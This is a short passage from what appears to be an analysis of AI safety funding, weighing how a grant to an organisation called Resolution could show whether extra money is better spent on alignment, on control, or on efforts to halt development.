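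To use the calculation in this section, a funder would need to know what extra money achieves, as well as where money goes now. Resolution's grant may help with that, because Resolution says it will either make progress towards alignment that people can be more confident in or look for evidence of why alignment is hard. If Resolution finds strong evidence that alignment is out of reach for now, extra money might do more good in control or in efforts to halt development, even if control would usually fail once alignment had failed.
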